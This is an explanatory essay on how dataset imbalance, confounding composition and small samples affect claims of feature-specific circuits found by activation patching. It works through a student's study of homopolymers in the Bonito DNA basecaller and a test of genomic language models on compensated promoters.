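# Dataset imbalance and small categories in claims about feature-specific circuits

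## What a claim of a feature-specific circuit says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers break the network into parts, interfere with them, and measure how the output changes. Many studies compare two groups of inputs, such as sentences with rare words and sentences with common ones, or stretches of DNA with and without a repeated letter. If some parts matter more for one group, researchers usually conclude that the network has machinery for whatever sets that group apart.

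The feature is the property that distinguishes the groups, and each group is a category. A feature-specific circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that matter for inputs with the feature and matter less, or not at all, for otherwise similar inputs without it. Otherwise similar inputs are hard to find because researchers rarely have inputs that differ in only one respect. Sometimes they have few inputs of any kind. One study of a DNA basecaller, a network that turns a sequencing machine's raw signal into letters, had 49 pairs to split between unequal groups.

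### Heads, blocks and circuits

Current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a channel through which all the parts communicate. Two kinds of component take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between tokens, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the last word. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately, using a layer of thousands of neurons.

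Every component adds to the same stream, so its output can reach any later component. A researcher can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed another. A circuit is a small piece of that graph. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require a circuit to recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on some task, and they acknowledge that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the outcome. It also matters how finely one divides the model into components. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 neurons.

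### Activation patching

The standard way to find out whether a component matters is activation patching. A component's activation is the set of numbers it puts out on a given input; patching replaces that activation with the one from a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. The clean run takes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. The model's answer is "Paris".
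2. The corrupted run takes "The Colosseum is in", and the answer is "Rome".
3. The patched run takes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. To measure the movement, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. They take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run and compute

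patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it switched the answer completely. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The score is 2/8, or 0.25.

That experiment restores an output, and the opposite one degrades it. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, inserts a Colosseum activation and measures how far the answer shifts towards "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two experiments test different things. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while degrading tests whether it is necessary to keep it. If an output needs components A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B still carries the wrong landmark, but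 degrading A alone breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one works, but degrading only one has no effect, because the other compensates. Real models have such backups, so a component with a score of zero in one category may still be helping to produce the answer there, with another component able to replace it.

A patching score also depends on the pair of prompts used, not just on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads. This can reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not a component that represents "the answer is a country", because that is true of both prompts. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that in indirect object identification, the task of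 working out which of two named people receives something, swapping the names can make different heads appear necessary than altering the sentence template does. The kind of corruption also changes the size of effects. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the subject of a sentence instead of replacing it with a similar subject, the peak effect across the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher.

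### Three claims that run together

A study of a component and a feature might claim that the component matters on inputs with the feature, that it matters more on those inputs than on others, or that it matters because of the feature. Each claim needs different evidence, and papers easily shift from one claim to the next.

A component matters on inputs with the feature only if patching it on those inputs changes the output, but Li and Subramani show that such a change is weak evidence that the component is specific to the feature. They extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice questions, and knocked out each circuit by setting its activations to zero. For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than knocking out a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, so the circuit mattered. But knocking out another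 task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much. Knocking out the task's own circuit lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points more under one extraction method, and 5.4 points more under a second. Circuits of individual neurons were far more task-specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. In one model, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Finding one of these components in the addition circuit is therefore no evidence that it is specific to addition.

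Li and Subramani kept the task fixed and exchanged the circuit. Studies of features mostly keep the component fixed and exchange the inputs, and the claim that it matters *more* on inputs with the feature is then a claim about a difference of two means:

D = mean patching score with the feature − mean patching score without it.

Both means are estimates. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the score on a single pair of prompts as a random variable, and the mean over a dataset as an estimate of the mean over all the pairs that the researchers could have drawn. Judging the estimate requires two measures of spread. The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from their mean. The standard error describes how far the mean itself would typically move if someone repeated the study with fresh inputs, and it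 equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar has a standard deviation of 30 milligrams per decilitre, so the standard error is 30/√36, or 5. Measuring more people would make the estimate of the average more precise without making individuals' blood sugar any more alike.

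Researchers often test the component in each category separately, find a statistically significant effect in one but not the other, and report a difference without testing D. Only a test of D can support that comparison. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes this mistake, which is more likely when a category is small. Suppose the mean score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both categories. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.02, so the mean is five standard errors above zero. With nine inputs, the standard error is about 0.067, so the mean is 1.5 standard errors above zero, short of the usual threshold of roughly two. The effect is significant in the large category and not in the small one, even though D is exactly zero.

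Even a large and well-measured D does not show that the component matters *because of* the feature. Patching is an experiment on the component, since the researcher sets its activation. But the researcher does not set the feature, so the comparison between categories is observational, and inputs with the feature may differ from inputs without it in other ways. If sentences with "not" in them are longer than sentences without it, a component that deals with long sentences will show a positive D for negation. To separate the effect of negation from that of length, a researcher has to add or remove "not" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, or find inputs that differ in little else.

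### From a difference to a circuit

Four assumptions lead from a measured difference to a feature-specific circuit.

1. *The categories are alike except for the feature.* This fails when a study compares rare words with common ones as they occur in ordinary text, because rare words, as Makou and colleagues note, tend to be longer and more often capitalised.
2. *The difference exceeds sampling noise.* This fails when a circuit changes with the draw of inputs, as it did for Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits from resampled data had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561: of all the edges found in either of two circuits, the two shared a little over half.
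3. *The score means the same thing in both categories.* This fails for raw probabilities, where, by Heimersheim and Nanda's reckoning, one and the same push on a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40.
4. *A different set of components means a different computation.* This fails when circuits look different but can stand in for one another, which is what Makou and colleagues found when they extracted 75 circuits from five language models.

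Noise is a serious problem even when the method uses no approximation. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly for each input, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With a faster and more common approximation, it was above the mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a circuit closely matched the model's average performance on a task but matched its performance on single inputs poorly.

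The same change in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on where the probability starts. Adding 2 to the logit of one answer multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, but one of 14 per cent to about 55 per cent. If the model is less sure on rare words, a component that raises the correct answer's logit equally for rare and common words will look specific to common ones. Logit differences avoid this, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust them most for a similar reason, but scaling the score to run from 0 to 1 can reintroduce the problem. The same shift of 1 in the logit difference scores 0.5 where the clean and corrupted runs are 2 apart, and 0.2 where they are 5 apart.

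### Unequal sizes and unequal composition

"Imbalance" can mean that one category has more inputs than the other, or that the categories contain different mixtures of inputs. Unequal sizes make an estimate less precise, so results from repeated studies would vary more widely around the right value. Different mixtures can bias the estimate, in which case the results would center on a wrong value.

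For sizes, the standard error of a difference between two means is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two categories and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of inputs. Take 40 inputs and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. Split 20 and 20, they give a standard error of 0.063; split 35 and 5, they give 0.096, half as much again. The small category sets a floor. With five inputs on one side, the standard error cannot fall below 0.089 even with a million on the other. Equal sizes are not always best, though. *Applications of statistical experimental designs to improve statistical inference in weed management* gives the rule for a fixed total: the optimal group sizes are proportional to the standard deviations, so if scores vary twice as much in one category, 27 inputs should go there and 13 to the other.

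None of this changes the expected value of D, because each mean is calculated within its own category. Brusaca, Mathiassen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of a difference in 24-hour physical behaviors between two groups*, checked this with data on the daily sitting, standing, moving and sleeping of 225 office workers. They redrew samples a thousand times for each of 96 designs, with the two groups in ratios of 1:1, 1:2 and 2:1. The number of participants did not change the estimated difference between the groups, but unequal groups generally gave less precise estimates for the same total number of participants.

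A study loses this protection if it pools all its inputs and extracts one circuit from the average, because the larger category dominates that average. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that pooling may recover only part of a mechanism that few of the examples use.

Composition is the make-up of a category in properties other than the feature, such as the share of its words that are long or the share of its DNA letters that are G. Suppose a component's patching score depends only on word length, and averages 0.5 for long words and 0.2 for short ones. If 80 per cent of the rare words and 30 per cent of the common words are long, the mean score is 0.44 for rare words and 0.29 for common ones. D is then 0.15, all of it due to word length rather than rarity. If both categories had the same share of long words, the expected D would be zero, even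 with five inputs in one category and five hundred in the other.

Word length is a confound in that example because it differs between the categories and could itself produce the measured difference. Samsa (2020), in *Some statistical memes which sound correct but aren't quite*, gives two conditions for confounding. The property must be associated with both the outcome (here the patching score) and the thing under study (here rarity). Neither condition depends on the amount of data, so a larger sample makes the answer more precise but does not reduce the bias.

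*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* gives a medical example, simulating an exposure that has no effect on an outcome and a weak confounder that slightly raises the chance of both. The true relative risk is 1, but as the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around a higher value, about 1.17 by the simulation's formulas. The interval may well include the true value when the sample is small, but excludes it when the sample is very large.

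Small categories can also differ in composition by chance. If a researcher draws five rare words and five common words from pools with the same share of long words, one sample may easily contain four long words and the other only one. This is sampling noise. It favours neither category over repeated draws, the standard error accounts for it, and it shrinks as inputs are added. If the pools themselves differ, adding inputs makes the samples reflect that difference more accurately but doesn't remove it.

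## Repeated bases in a DNA basecaller: 49 pairs in unequal groups

*Bonito Activation Patching Homopolymers*, by an undergraduate engineering student, KnockbackNemo, used activation patching to look for components of a DNA basecaller that handle homopolymers, which are runs of one repeated base, such as AAAAA. It compared 35 pairs of signals that contained a run with 14 that did not. Results for the two groups differed too little to support any conclusion about homopolymers, and the student named the imbalances in the data as a possible reason. The groups may also have differed in composition. The published figures are enough to work out how large an effect the study could have detected, and how a difference in composition could have produced a false effect or hidden a real one.

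### From an electric current to letters

A nanopore sequencer passes a strand of DNA through a tiny pore and records the electric current across it. The current depends on the few bases inside the pore, so it changes as the strand moves. A basecaller turns this recording into the letters A, C, G and T, a task that Davis, in *Transforming Basecalling in Genomic Sequencing*, likens to voice recognition. Davis works for Oxford Nanopore Technologies, which develops Bonito, the basecaller that the student patched. The student used version 5.2.0 of Bonito's largest model, which has 18 transformer layers and 78.7 million parameters. In the tests in *dorado v2* (2026), this model had a median accuracy of 99.13 per cent per read (the sequence from one strand), higher than a newer but smaller model from the same company.

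The model first condenses the recording into a shorter series of vectors using convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal. Transformer layers then refine these vectors, each using an MLP block and eight attention heads that combine information only from neighbouring points. At every timestep, the last stage scores each possible move from one window of five bases to the next, such as from GAAAA to AAAAA. A search through these scores finds a probable sequence.

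Runs of the same base are hard to read because the current gives little information about their length. Most steps of the strand bring a different set of bases into the pore. In the middle of a long run of As, each step replaces an A with another A, and Kovaka, Hook and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncalled4 improves nanopore DNA and RNA modification detection* that the current then barely changes. The main clue to the run's length is how long the current stays flat, which is unreliable because the strand moves unevenly. Kovaka and colleagues found that a base typically stays for eight samples of the current, with a standard deviation of 14.

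Current machines take about 12.5 samples per base, according to *ONT-only accuracy* (2023), so a run of nine bases lasts about 112 samples on average and a run of ten about 125. If the time each base stayed in the pore varied independently with a standard deviation of 14 samples, the duration of a nine-base run would have a standard deviation of 42 samples, more than three times the 12.5-sample difference that the basecaller has to detect.

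Early basecallers often misread the flat signal as a stalled strand. *From squiggle to basepair* describes two that returned about five bases for every run longer than five. Newer models do far better, but misread runs remain their most common serious error. The student later patched a model that *Dorado v1.0.0 and the v5.2.0 basecalling models* (2025) had tested by assembling bacterial genomes 30 times, each time from many overlapping reads. Most random errors cancel out in such an assembly, but errors remained at 79 places, and 44 of them were runs of the wrong length.

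### What the student patched and found

The student used eight of the ten reads in a public file and searched them for runs of repeated bases with a script. The student then added noise to the signal, or dampened it, until the model's output differed from the original by one base. The original signal was the clean input, and the altered signal was the corrupted input. In a typical pair, the model might output five As for the clean signal and six for the corrupted one.

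The student patched whole layers, MLP blocks, attention blocks and single heads, a total of 198 components across 18 layers with eight heads each. The student tested each component in both directions, restoring the clean output and degrading it. Every patch changes the logits at many timesteps, so the student used the largest change, scaled in the usual way, as the component's score.

Patching the whole final layer gave a score of exactly 1, as it had to, because the later stages receive nothing else from the transformer. This confirmed that the code was patching the right place. MLP blocks generally scored higher than attention blocks, especially in the early and late layers, and the gap narrowed at points in the middle layers. A few heads scored much higher than the rest. These findings are about the basecaller in general, and the student presented them that way.

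Unexpectedly, the non-homopolymer group had higher scores in every kind of test. This was the only consistent difference between the groups, and the student could not explain it. A circuit for homopolymers should raise the scores of some components on inputs with runs, not lower the scores of layers, MLP blocks and heads alike. A shift at every level more likely comes from something that affects every score, such as how the student altered the signals or summarised the changes over time.

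KnockbackNemo describes the comparison group as "not a true control", and the student listed several imbalances:

- The homopolymer group had 35 pairs and the other group 14.
- Only 3 of the 49 pairs involved the base T.
- Of the 35 runs, 27 were four or five bases long.

The short runs matter because basecallers count them fairly well. *Sequencing DNA with nanopores* found that an older basecaller read over 70 per cent of runs correctly up to a length of five, or four for human DNA and for bacteria rich in G and C, but only a quarter at length eight. The model's five-base windows are another reason to expect short and long runs to differ. The fifth A in a row changes the window from GAAAA to AAAAA, but a sixth leaves it unchanged, so the model has to distinguish a step from no step. If Bonito has a component that counts long runs, most of the student's pairs may have barely used it.

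### A gap with no homopolymer effect

Base composition could create a false difference here, as word length did for rare and common words. In an invented example, a head scores 0.8 when the altered base is an A and 0.4 when it is any other base, whether or not the base is in a run. The altered base is an A in 70 per cent of the homopolymer group and 20 per cent of the other group.

| Altered base | Head's score in either group | Share of homopolymer pairs | Share of other pairs |
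|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 70% | 20% |
| C, G or T | 0.4 | 30% | 80% |
| **Mean score** | | **0.68** | **0.48** |

The first mean is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the second is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. The gap of 0.20 would look like evidence of a homopolymer head, even though the head does not respond to runs.

Base composition can also hide a real effect, which matters for a study that found no clear difference. Suppose the head scores 0.2 higher on runs, whatever the base, giving 1.0 on runs of A and 0.6 on runs of other bases, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 outside runs. If A makes up 20 per cent of the homopolymer group and 70 per cent of the other group, both groups average 0.68 despite the effect.

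Bases differ in ways that could affect patching scores. Kovaka and colleagues found that in runs of nine or more identical bases, the rate of missing bases depended more on the base than on which of two generations of pore had read the run. The rate was highest for C, with a base missing in 26 per cent of reads. They also found that G tends to pass through the pore more slowly and C more quickly. The student's total of three T pairs does not show whether the groups had the same mixture of bases, but groups this small could easily differ.

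The remedy is to compare the groups separately for A and for the other bases, then average. In the table, the difference between the groups is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for A and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for the other bases. To get a single figure for each group, a researcher weights both groups by the same shares of bases, say 45 per cent A and 55 per cent others. Both means are then 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the gap disappears.

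Health statisticians use the same method to compare death rates between an old population and a young one. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* describes it as calculating the rate a population would have if its ages matched those of a standard population. Kitagawa's method, which *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* sets out, splits the difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to differences within each stratum. In the table, composition accounts for the whole gap of 0.20. If the head also scored 0.1 higher on runs of every base, the gap would be 0.30, with 0.20 due to composition and 0.10 to runs.

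The reweighted result depends on the chosen weights unless runs have the same effect for every base. Suppose the head scores 0.2 higher on runs of A and no higher on other runs. The average homopolymer effect is then 0.14 if A gets 70 per cent of the weight and 0.04 if it gets 20 per cent. Both averages are correct, but they describe different mixtures of DNA. A researcher should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results and report the difference for each base alongside the average.

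### When a base is missing from one group

Reweighting needs a score for every base in both groups. If one group has no T, it has no score for T, and changing the weights can't supply one.

Suppose the homopolymer group has equal shares of the four bases and the other group has no T, and consider two more invented heads. The first scores 0.8 on any T, inside or outside a run, and 0.4 on the other bases. The second scores 0.8 on runs of T and 0.4 on everything else, including single Ts. Both heads average 0.5 in the homopolymer group and 0.4 in the other, and neither shows a difference between the groups within A, C or G. The two heads would produce identical data, although only the second head's score depends on whether the T is in a run. The researcher needs a T outside a run to tell them apart.

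Epidemiologists use the term positivity for the requirement that every combination of background properties occur in both groups. When it fails, one option is to assume that the missing cell behaves like the others. The estimate then has to extrapolate beyond the data, and *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* warns that this can produce unstable or misleading effects. The other option is to drop T from both groups. This makes the comparison fair, but it answers a different question because the result covers only A, C and G. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* makes the same point about restricting a sample to the people for whom both groups overlap.

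A cell can be empty by chance or because no case could fill it. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of stroke patients who arrive after more than 24 hours and so, under current guidelines, cannot have clot-dissolving treatment. More data will not supply treated patients of that kind. A missing T in the basecaller study would be due to the small number of reads, and more reads would fix it. But a base outside a run has a run length of one by definition, so no study can match the two groups on run length. A study can only vary run length and check whether the scores change with it.

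Nearly empty cells are also a problem. Suppose two of the three T pairs were in the homopolymer group and one in the other, and let σ be the standard deviation of scores within a group. The difference between groups for T alone would have a standard error of σ√(1/2 + 1/1), or 1.22σ. If the researcher weighted the four bases equally, T would add 0.31σ of uncertainty to the average, about as much as the total for the unadjusted comparison of all 49 pairs. Weighting T by its 6 per cent share of the data would cut that to 0.07σ, but T would then barely affect the average.

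### What 35 and 14 pairs can detect

If scores vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference between their means is

σ√(1/35 + 1/14) = σ√0.1 ≈ 0.32σ.

An observed difference has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. For four studies in five to pass it, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The standard error here is 0.32σ, so the minimum detectable difference is about 0.89σ. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the study could reliably detect a difference of 0.18 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. It would probably miss anything much smaller, so the lack of a clear difference does not rule out a moderate homopolymer effect.

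The uneven split was responsible for little of this. Two groups of 20 would have the same standard error, since 1/20 + 1/20 is also 0.1, so the 49 pairs were worth 40 evenly divided ones. Splitting all 49 as evenly as possible would have lowered the minimum detectable difference only from 0.89σ to 0.80σ. Doubling both groups, to 70 and 28, would have lowered it to 0.63σ. Adding only homopolymer pairs would have been a poor investment: with 14 pairs on the other side, the figure cannot fall below 0.75σ. (How many pairs a new study should plan for is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

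These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but all 49 came from at most eight reads. Pairs from the same read share a molecule and a pore, so their scores may be similar. With about six pairs per read, if two scores from the same read had a correlation of 0.2, a mean over the 49 pairs would be as precise as a mean over 24 independent ones. The difference between the groups is less affected if each read contributes pairs to both, because anything unusual about a read then shifts both means in the same direction.

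These calculations do not correct for differences in composition between the groups. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the invented head's false gap of 0.20 would be statistically significant in about 88 per cent of studies with groups of 35 and 14 pairs, and in about 94 per cent of studies with an even split.

### Signals that no DNA produced

The corruption method may also contribute to the difference. The student dampened signals or added noise by trial and error until the decoded sequence changed by one base, and acknowledged that this might have introduced artefacts. The altered signals do not correspond to any true sequence, whereas swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum in a prompt produces an ordinary sentence with a right answer.

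Zhang and Nanda's comparison of corruption methods gives some reason for concern. In GPT-2 small, adding noise to a repeated name and replacing the name picked out different sets of heads. Under noise, one head that normally helps the model detect a repeated name appeared to harm performance, and its usual attention to the earlier mention largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect, on what they call tentative evidence, that noise pushes the model outside the conditions in which it normally works. The problem may be milder in a basecaller, which has learned to cope with the noise that real recordings always contain. A dampened signal may be less familiar to it than noise.

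The comparison would be biased if one group needed odder signals than the other, which is quite possible here. The length of a run is already uncertain, so a slight disturbance may be enough to make the basecaller read five As as six. Changing the call for a base with distinctive neighbours may take a much stronger disturbance. The student did not test whether the alterations differed in strength, but if the strengths did differ, every component's score could differ between the groups.

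*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically one way this could happen. A degrading score combines the component's own effect with an interaction, which is how much that effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. A restoring score contains only the component's own effect. In the earlier example, restoring a component raised the logit difference from −4 to −2, an effect of 2. If degrading the same component lowered it from 4 to 1, an effect of 3, the interaction would be 3 − 2 = 1.

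The interaction can grow with the strength of the corruption. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers curve. If one group's corruption moves both the component and its bypass twice as far, this bound is four times as high. In their experiments, restoring and degrading ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically when the two inputs differed by a single word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation fell to about 0.51 on a task with less similar inputs. The student found that the two directions mostly but not always agreed. Checking whether they disagreed more in one group would test for uneven corruption using scores the student already has.

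The student's selection of pairs could introduce a further difference. KnockbackNemo's scripts used one decoding method to find runs and another to check the altered signals, and discarded some data when the two disagreed. If disagreements were more common for certain bases or lengths, the remaining pairs would have a different mix of bases and lengths from the original reads. The student then patched only some of these pairs because computing power was limited.

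### Taking the highest of many timesteps

The student kept only the largest change in each pair because a change of one base does not always appear at the same timestep, and averaging misaligned scores might have cancelled real effects. The student also noted that taking the maximum inflates the scores.

To estimate the inflation, suppose a component has no real effect on the answer, and patching it only shifts the scores randomly, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 at each timestep. If the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero on average, giving the component a score of about 0.13. With 1,000 timesteps the score would be about 0.16, and with 100 timesteps but twice the standard deviation, about 0.25.

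A group whose signals are longer or more disturbed will therefore have higher scores throughout the network. This could explain the non-homopolymer group's higher scores if its signals needed stronger corruption. Taking the maximum also discards where the change occurred, so two components can get the same score even if patching one corrects the run and patching the other disturbs something forty bases away.

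Brain-wave researchers have a version of this problem. People who try hard to be accurate make fewer mistakes, so their average brain wave after a mistake comes from fewer trials. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* attributes part of their higher peaks to the extra noise left in that average. The student took the peak within each pair before averaging, which prevents a small group from scoring higher just because it is small, but scatter and signal length still affect the score.

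### A design that crosses base, length and corruption

A better study would vary base, run length and type of corruption independently. It could use all four bases, run lengths of one, four, six and eight, and three types of corruption (added noise, dampening and simulation). That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, so the student's 49 pairs would have been enough to cover each one once.

Every pair should differ by the removal of one base, so that a run of eight becomes seven and a lone base disappears. Otherwise the study might compare a miscounted run with a substituted letter. The simulated pairs would address the lack of a known true sequence. Kovaka and colleagues work with pore models, which give the expected current for each short sequence of bases. A researcher could use one to generate a signal for six As and another for five, with the same noise, and slow the bases after the shorter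 run slightly so that both recordings have the same length. Such signals are cleaner than real ones, so they should supplement the altered recordings rather than replace them.

With ten pairs in each combination, the study would have 360 pairs with runs and 120 without. A quarter of each group would be A, so a head that responds to A could no longer create a gap between the groups. If scores vary equally in both groups and the pairs are independent, the minimum detectable difference would be about 0.30σ, a third of the original figure. Searching for the best of 144 heads would need a stricter threshold, because some heads will differ by chance.

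Finding the inputs would be the hard part, because long runs of C and G are much rarer in human DNA than long runs of A and T, and a file of ten reads is unlikely to contain enough of them. The researcher would need larger public datasets or synthetic DNA. *NanoMnT* found that the bases on either side of a short repeat are associated with accuracy, so these bases should stay the same across run lengths where possible. Each read should supply pairs to as many combinations as possible.

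The researcher should also adjust each corruption until the gap between the clean and corrupted logits is similar in every combination, and average the change over a fixed window around the removed base instead of taking the highest value anywhere. A head that counts repeats should then score higher as runs get longer, for all four bases and all three types of corruption, whereas a head that responds to A would already score high on a single A.

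## Base composition and gene-level baselines in biological models

Base composition may have distorted the basecaller study, but nobody measured its effect there. Two 2026 studies of other biological models did measure the effect of a simple property. In one, the scores from DNA language models mostly followed the number of As and Ts, although the models had appeared to recognise sequences that make up for a damaged genetic switch. In the other, links between genes read from a model's attention predicted experimental results less well than a statistic that needs no model.

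### Promoters and compensation

A promoter is the stretch of DNA where the enzyme RNA polymerase starts copying a gene. In a well-studied type from the bacterium *E. coli*, the enzyme recognises two six-letter sequences: TTGACA, about 35 bases before the starting point (the −35 box), and TATAAT, about 10 bases before it (the −10 box).

A mutation in the −10 box weakens the promoter, but other sequences can compensate. One is the UP element, nine bases that are mostly A and T, which gives the enzyme an extra contact upstream of the −35 box. Another is the triplet TGT just before the −10 box. Both work only in the right place. An UP element on the wrong side of the −35 box does nothing, even though the promoter contains the same bases.

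*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) separates position from composition. It scores 650 promoter sequences, each 100 bases long and in one of eight classes, with five genomic language models, which learn to predict the bases in DNA much as other language models learn to predict words. The score is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each base. A higher score means the sequence is more typical of DNA as the model has learned it.

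Three classes matter most:

- The 100 broken promoters have the −10 box TGTAAT instead of TATAAT.
- The 100 compensated promoters have the same broken box, plus an UP element and the TGT triplet.
- The 50 scrambled promoters have the same letters as the compensated ones, but the UP element is 25 bases further along, past the −35 box.

A model that has learned how compensation works should score compensated promoters above both broken and scrambled ones, while a model that responds only to composition should score them above only the broken ones.

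| Model | Compensated above broken | Compensated above scrambled | Correlation of score with AT content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% | 0.78 |
| Evo2-1B | 60% | 46% | 0.96 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 54% | 40% | not tested |
| GROVER | 52% | 52% | not tested |
| Caduceus | 49% | 42% | 0.87 |

After Cheng and Zhang corrected for testing several models, only HyenaDNA's result of 63 per cent differed significantly from chance. Against the scrambled promoters, all five models scored near or below 50 per cent.

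The last column comes from an experiment that varied the share of A and T in the background from 30 to 80 per cent and kept the boxes unchanged. Scores rose strongly with AT content in all three models tested, although HyenaDNA's first dipped between 30 and 40 per cent. Cheng and Zhang also replaced the UP element with random bases with the same AT content. HyenaDNA then scored compensated promoters above broken ones 62 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as with the real element. When the element was only 56 per cent A and T, the rate was 54 per cent.

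The random element is weaker evidence than it looks. Cheng and Zhang wrote a simple scoring formula with about 100 parameters to show that the benchmark was solvable, and it gives the UP bonus to any sequence in the right place that is at least 70 per cent A and T. A random AT-rich stretch counts as an UP element under this formula, so even a model that handled compensation perfectly could have treated the random element like a real one. Only the scrambled promoters can separate the effect of composition from that of position.

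### What fifty scrambled promoters can show

With 50 sequences, a proportion near 0.5 has a 95 per cent margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14.

HyenaDNA's 0.48 is therefore compatible with a true rate from 0.34 to 0.62, so the model might have no preference for the right position, or a modest one. The drop from 0.63 to 0.48 is also uncertain because, if the two proportions are independent, the difference is 0.15 with a margin of about 0.17. Concluding that the rates differ because only one result is significant would be the mistake that Makin and Orban de Xivry describe.

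On average, HyenaDNA scored compensated promoters 0.53 log-likelihood units higher than broken ones and 0.61 higher than scrambled ones. If composition explained the whole advantage over broken promoters, the lead over scrambled ones should have been about zero. But neither lead is larger than its noise, so the averages do not show that HyenaDNA recognises position.

The control may also be milder than its name suggests. Cheng and Zhang describe moving only the UP element, so the TGT triplet apparently stays beside the −10 box and a scrambled promoter keeps one of its two compensating elements.

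Fifty sequences are enough, however, to rule out reliable sensitivity to position. The simple formula scored compensated promoters above scrambled ones 98 per cent of the time, and a version that used only the relative order and spacing of the elements, not their fixed positions, did so 92 per cent of the time. No model came close to either figure. More scrambled promoters would settle whether a weaker preference exists, and about 400 would cut the margin to 0.05. Testing them would take little compute, since scoring all 650 sequences with every model took around four hours on one workstation.

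Some of the study's more striking claims are based on even smaller samples. In a test with 30 sequences per position, Evo2-1B and Caduceus gave slightly higher scores to promoters with the UP element in the wrong place, by 0.55 and 0.75 units. For HyenaDNA, the standard error of such a difference is about 1 unit. If the other two models' scores vary as much, neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

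The claim that composition outweighs position 46-fold has the same problem, because its denominator is HyenaDNA's position effect of 0.46 units. The numerator, 21 units, comes from raising the background's AT content by 50 percentage points, a far bigger change than moving nine bases. A fairer comparison is removing the UP element altogether, which caused a drop of 3.7 units, or eight times the position effect.

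### Why broken promoters outscored intact ones

AT content cannot fully explain the scores. Changing TATAAT to TGTAAT replaces an A with a G, so a model that simply gave higher scores to sequences with more A and T would score the broken promoter lower. All five models instead gave the synthetic broken promoters higher average scores than the intact ones. For Evo2-1B and GROVER, the gap was about as small as the gap from random numbers, but HyenaDNA's was 1.8 units, about three standard errors.

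In an appendix, Cheng and Zhang suggest that TGTAAT is more common than TATAAT in the human genome, which HyenaDNA learned from. They give no counts, but the idea is plausible because TGTAAT occurs in Alu, a repeated sequence with about a million copies in that genome. If so, the scores depend on the frequency of short sequences as well as on single letters, and the conclusion that AT content "entirely" drives the apparent sensitivity to compensation is too strong.

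One advantage of moving the UP element as a block, instead of shuffling its letters, is that the scrambled promoter keeps the element's short sequences as well as its composition, apart from sequences at the edges. Shuffling single letters would have destroyed those sequences, so a model that had learned only common six-letter sequences might have passed the test.

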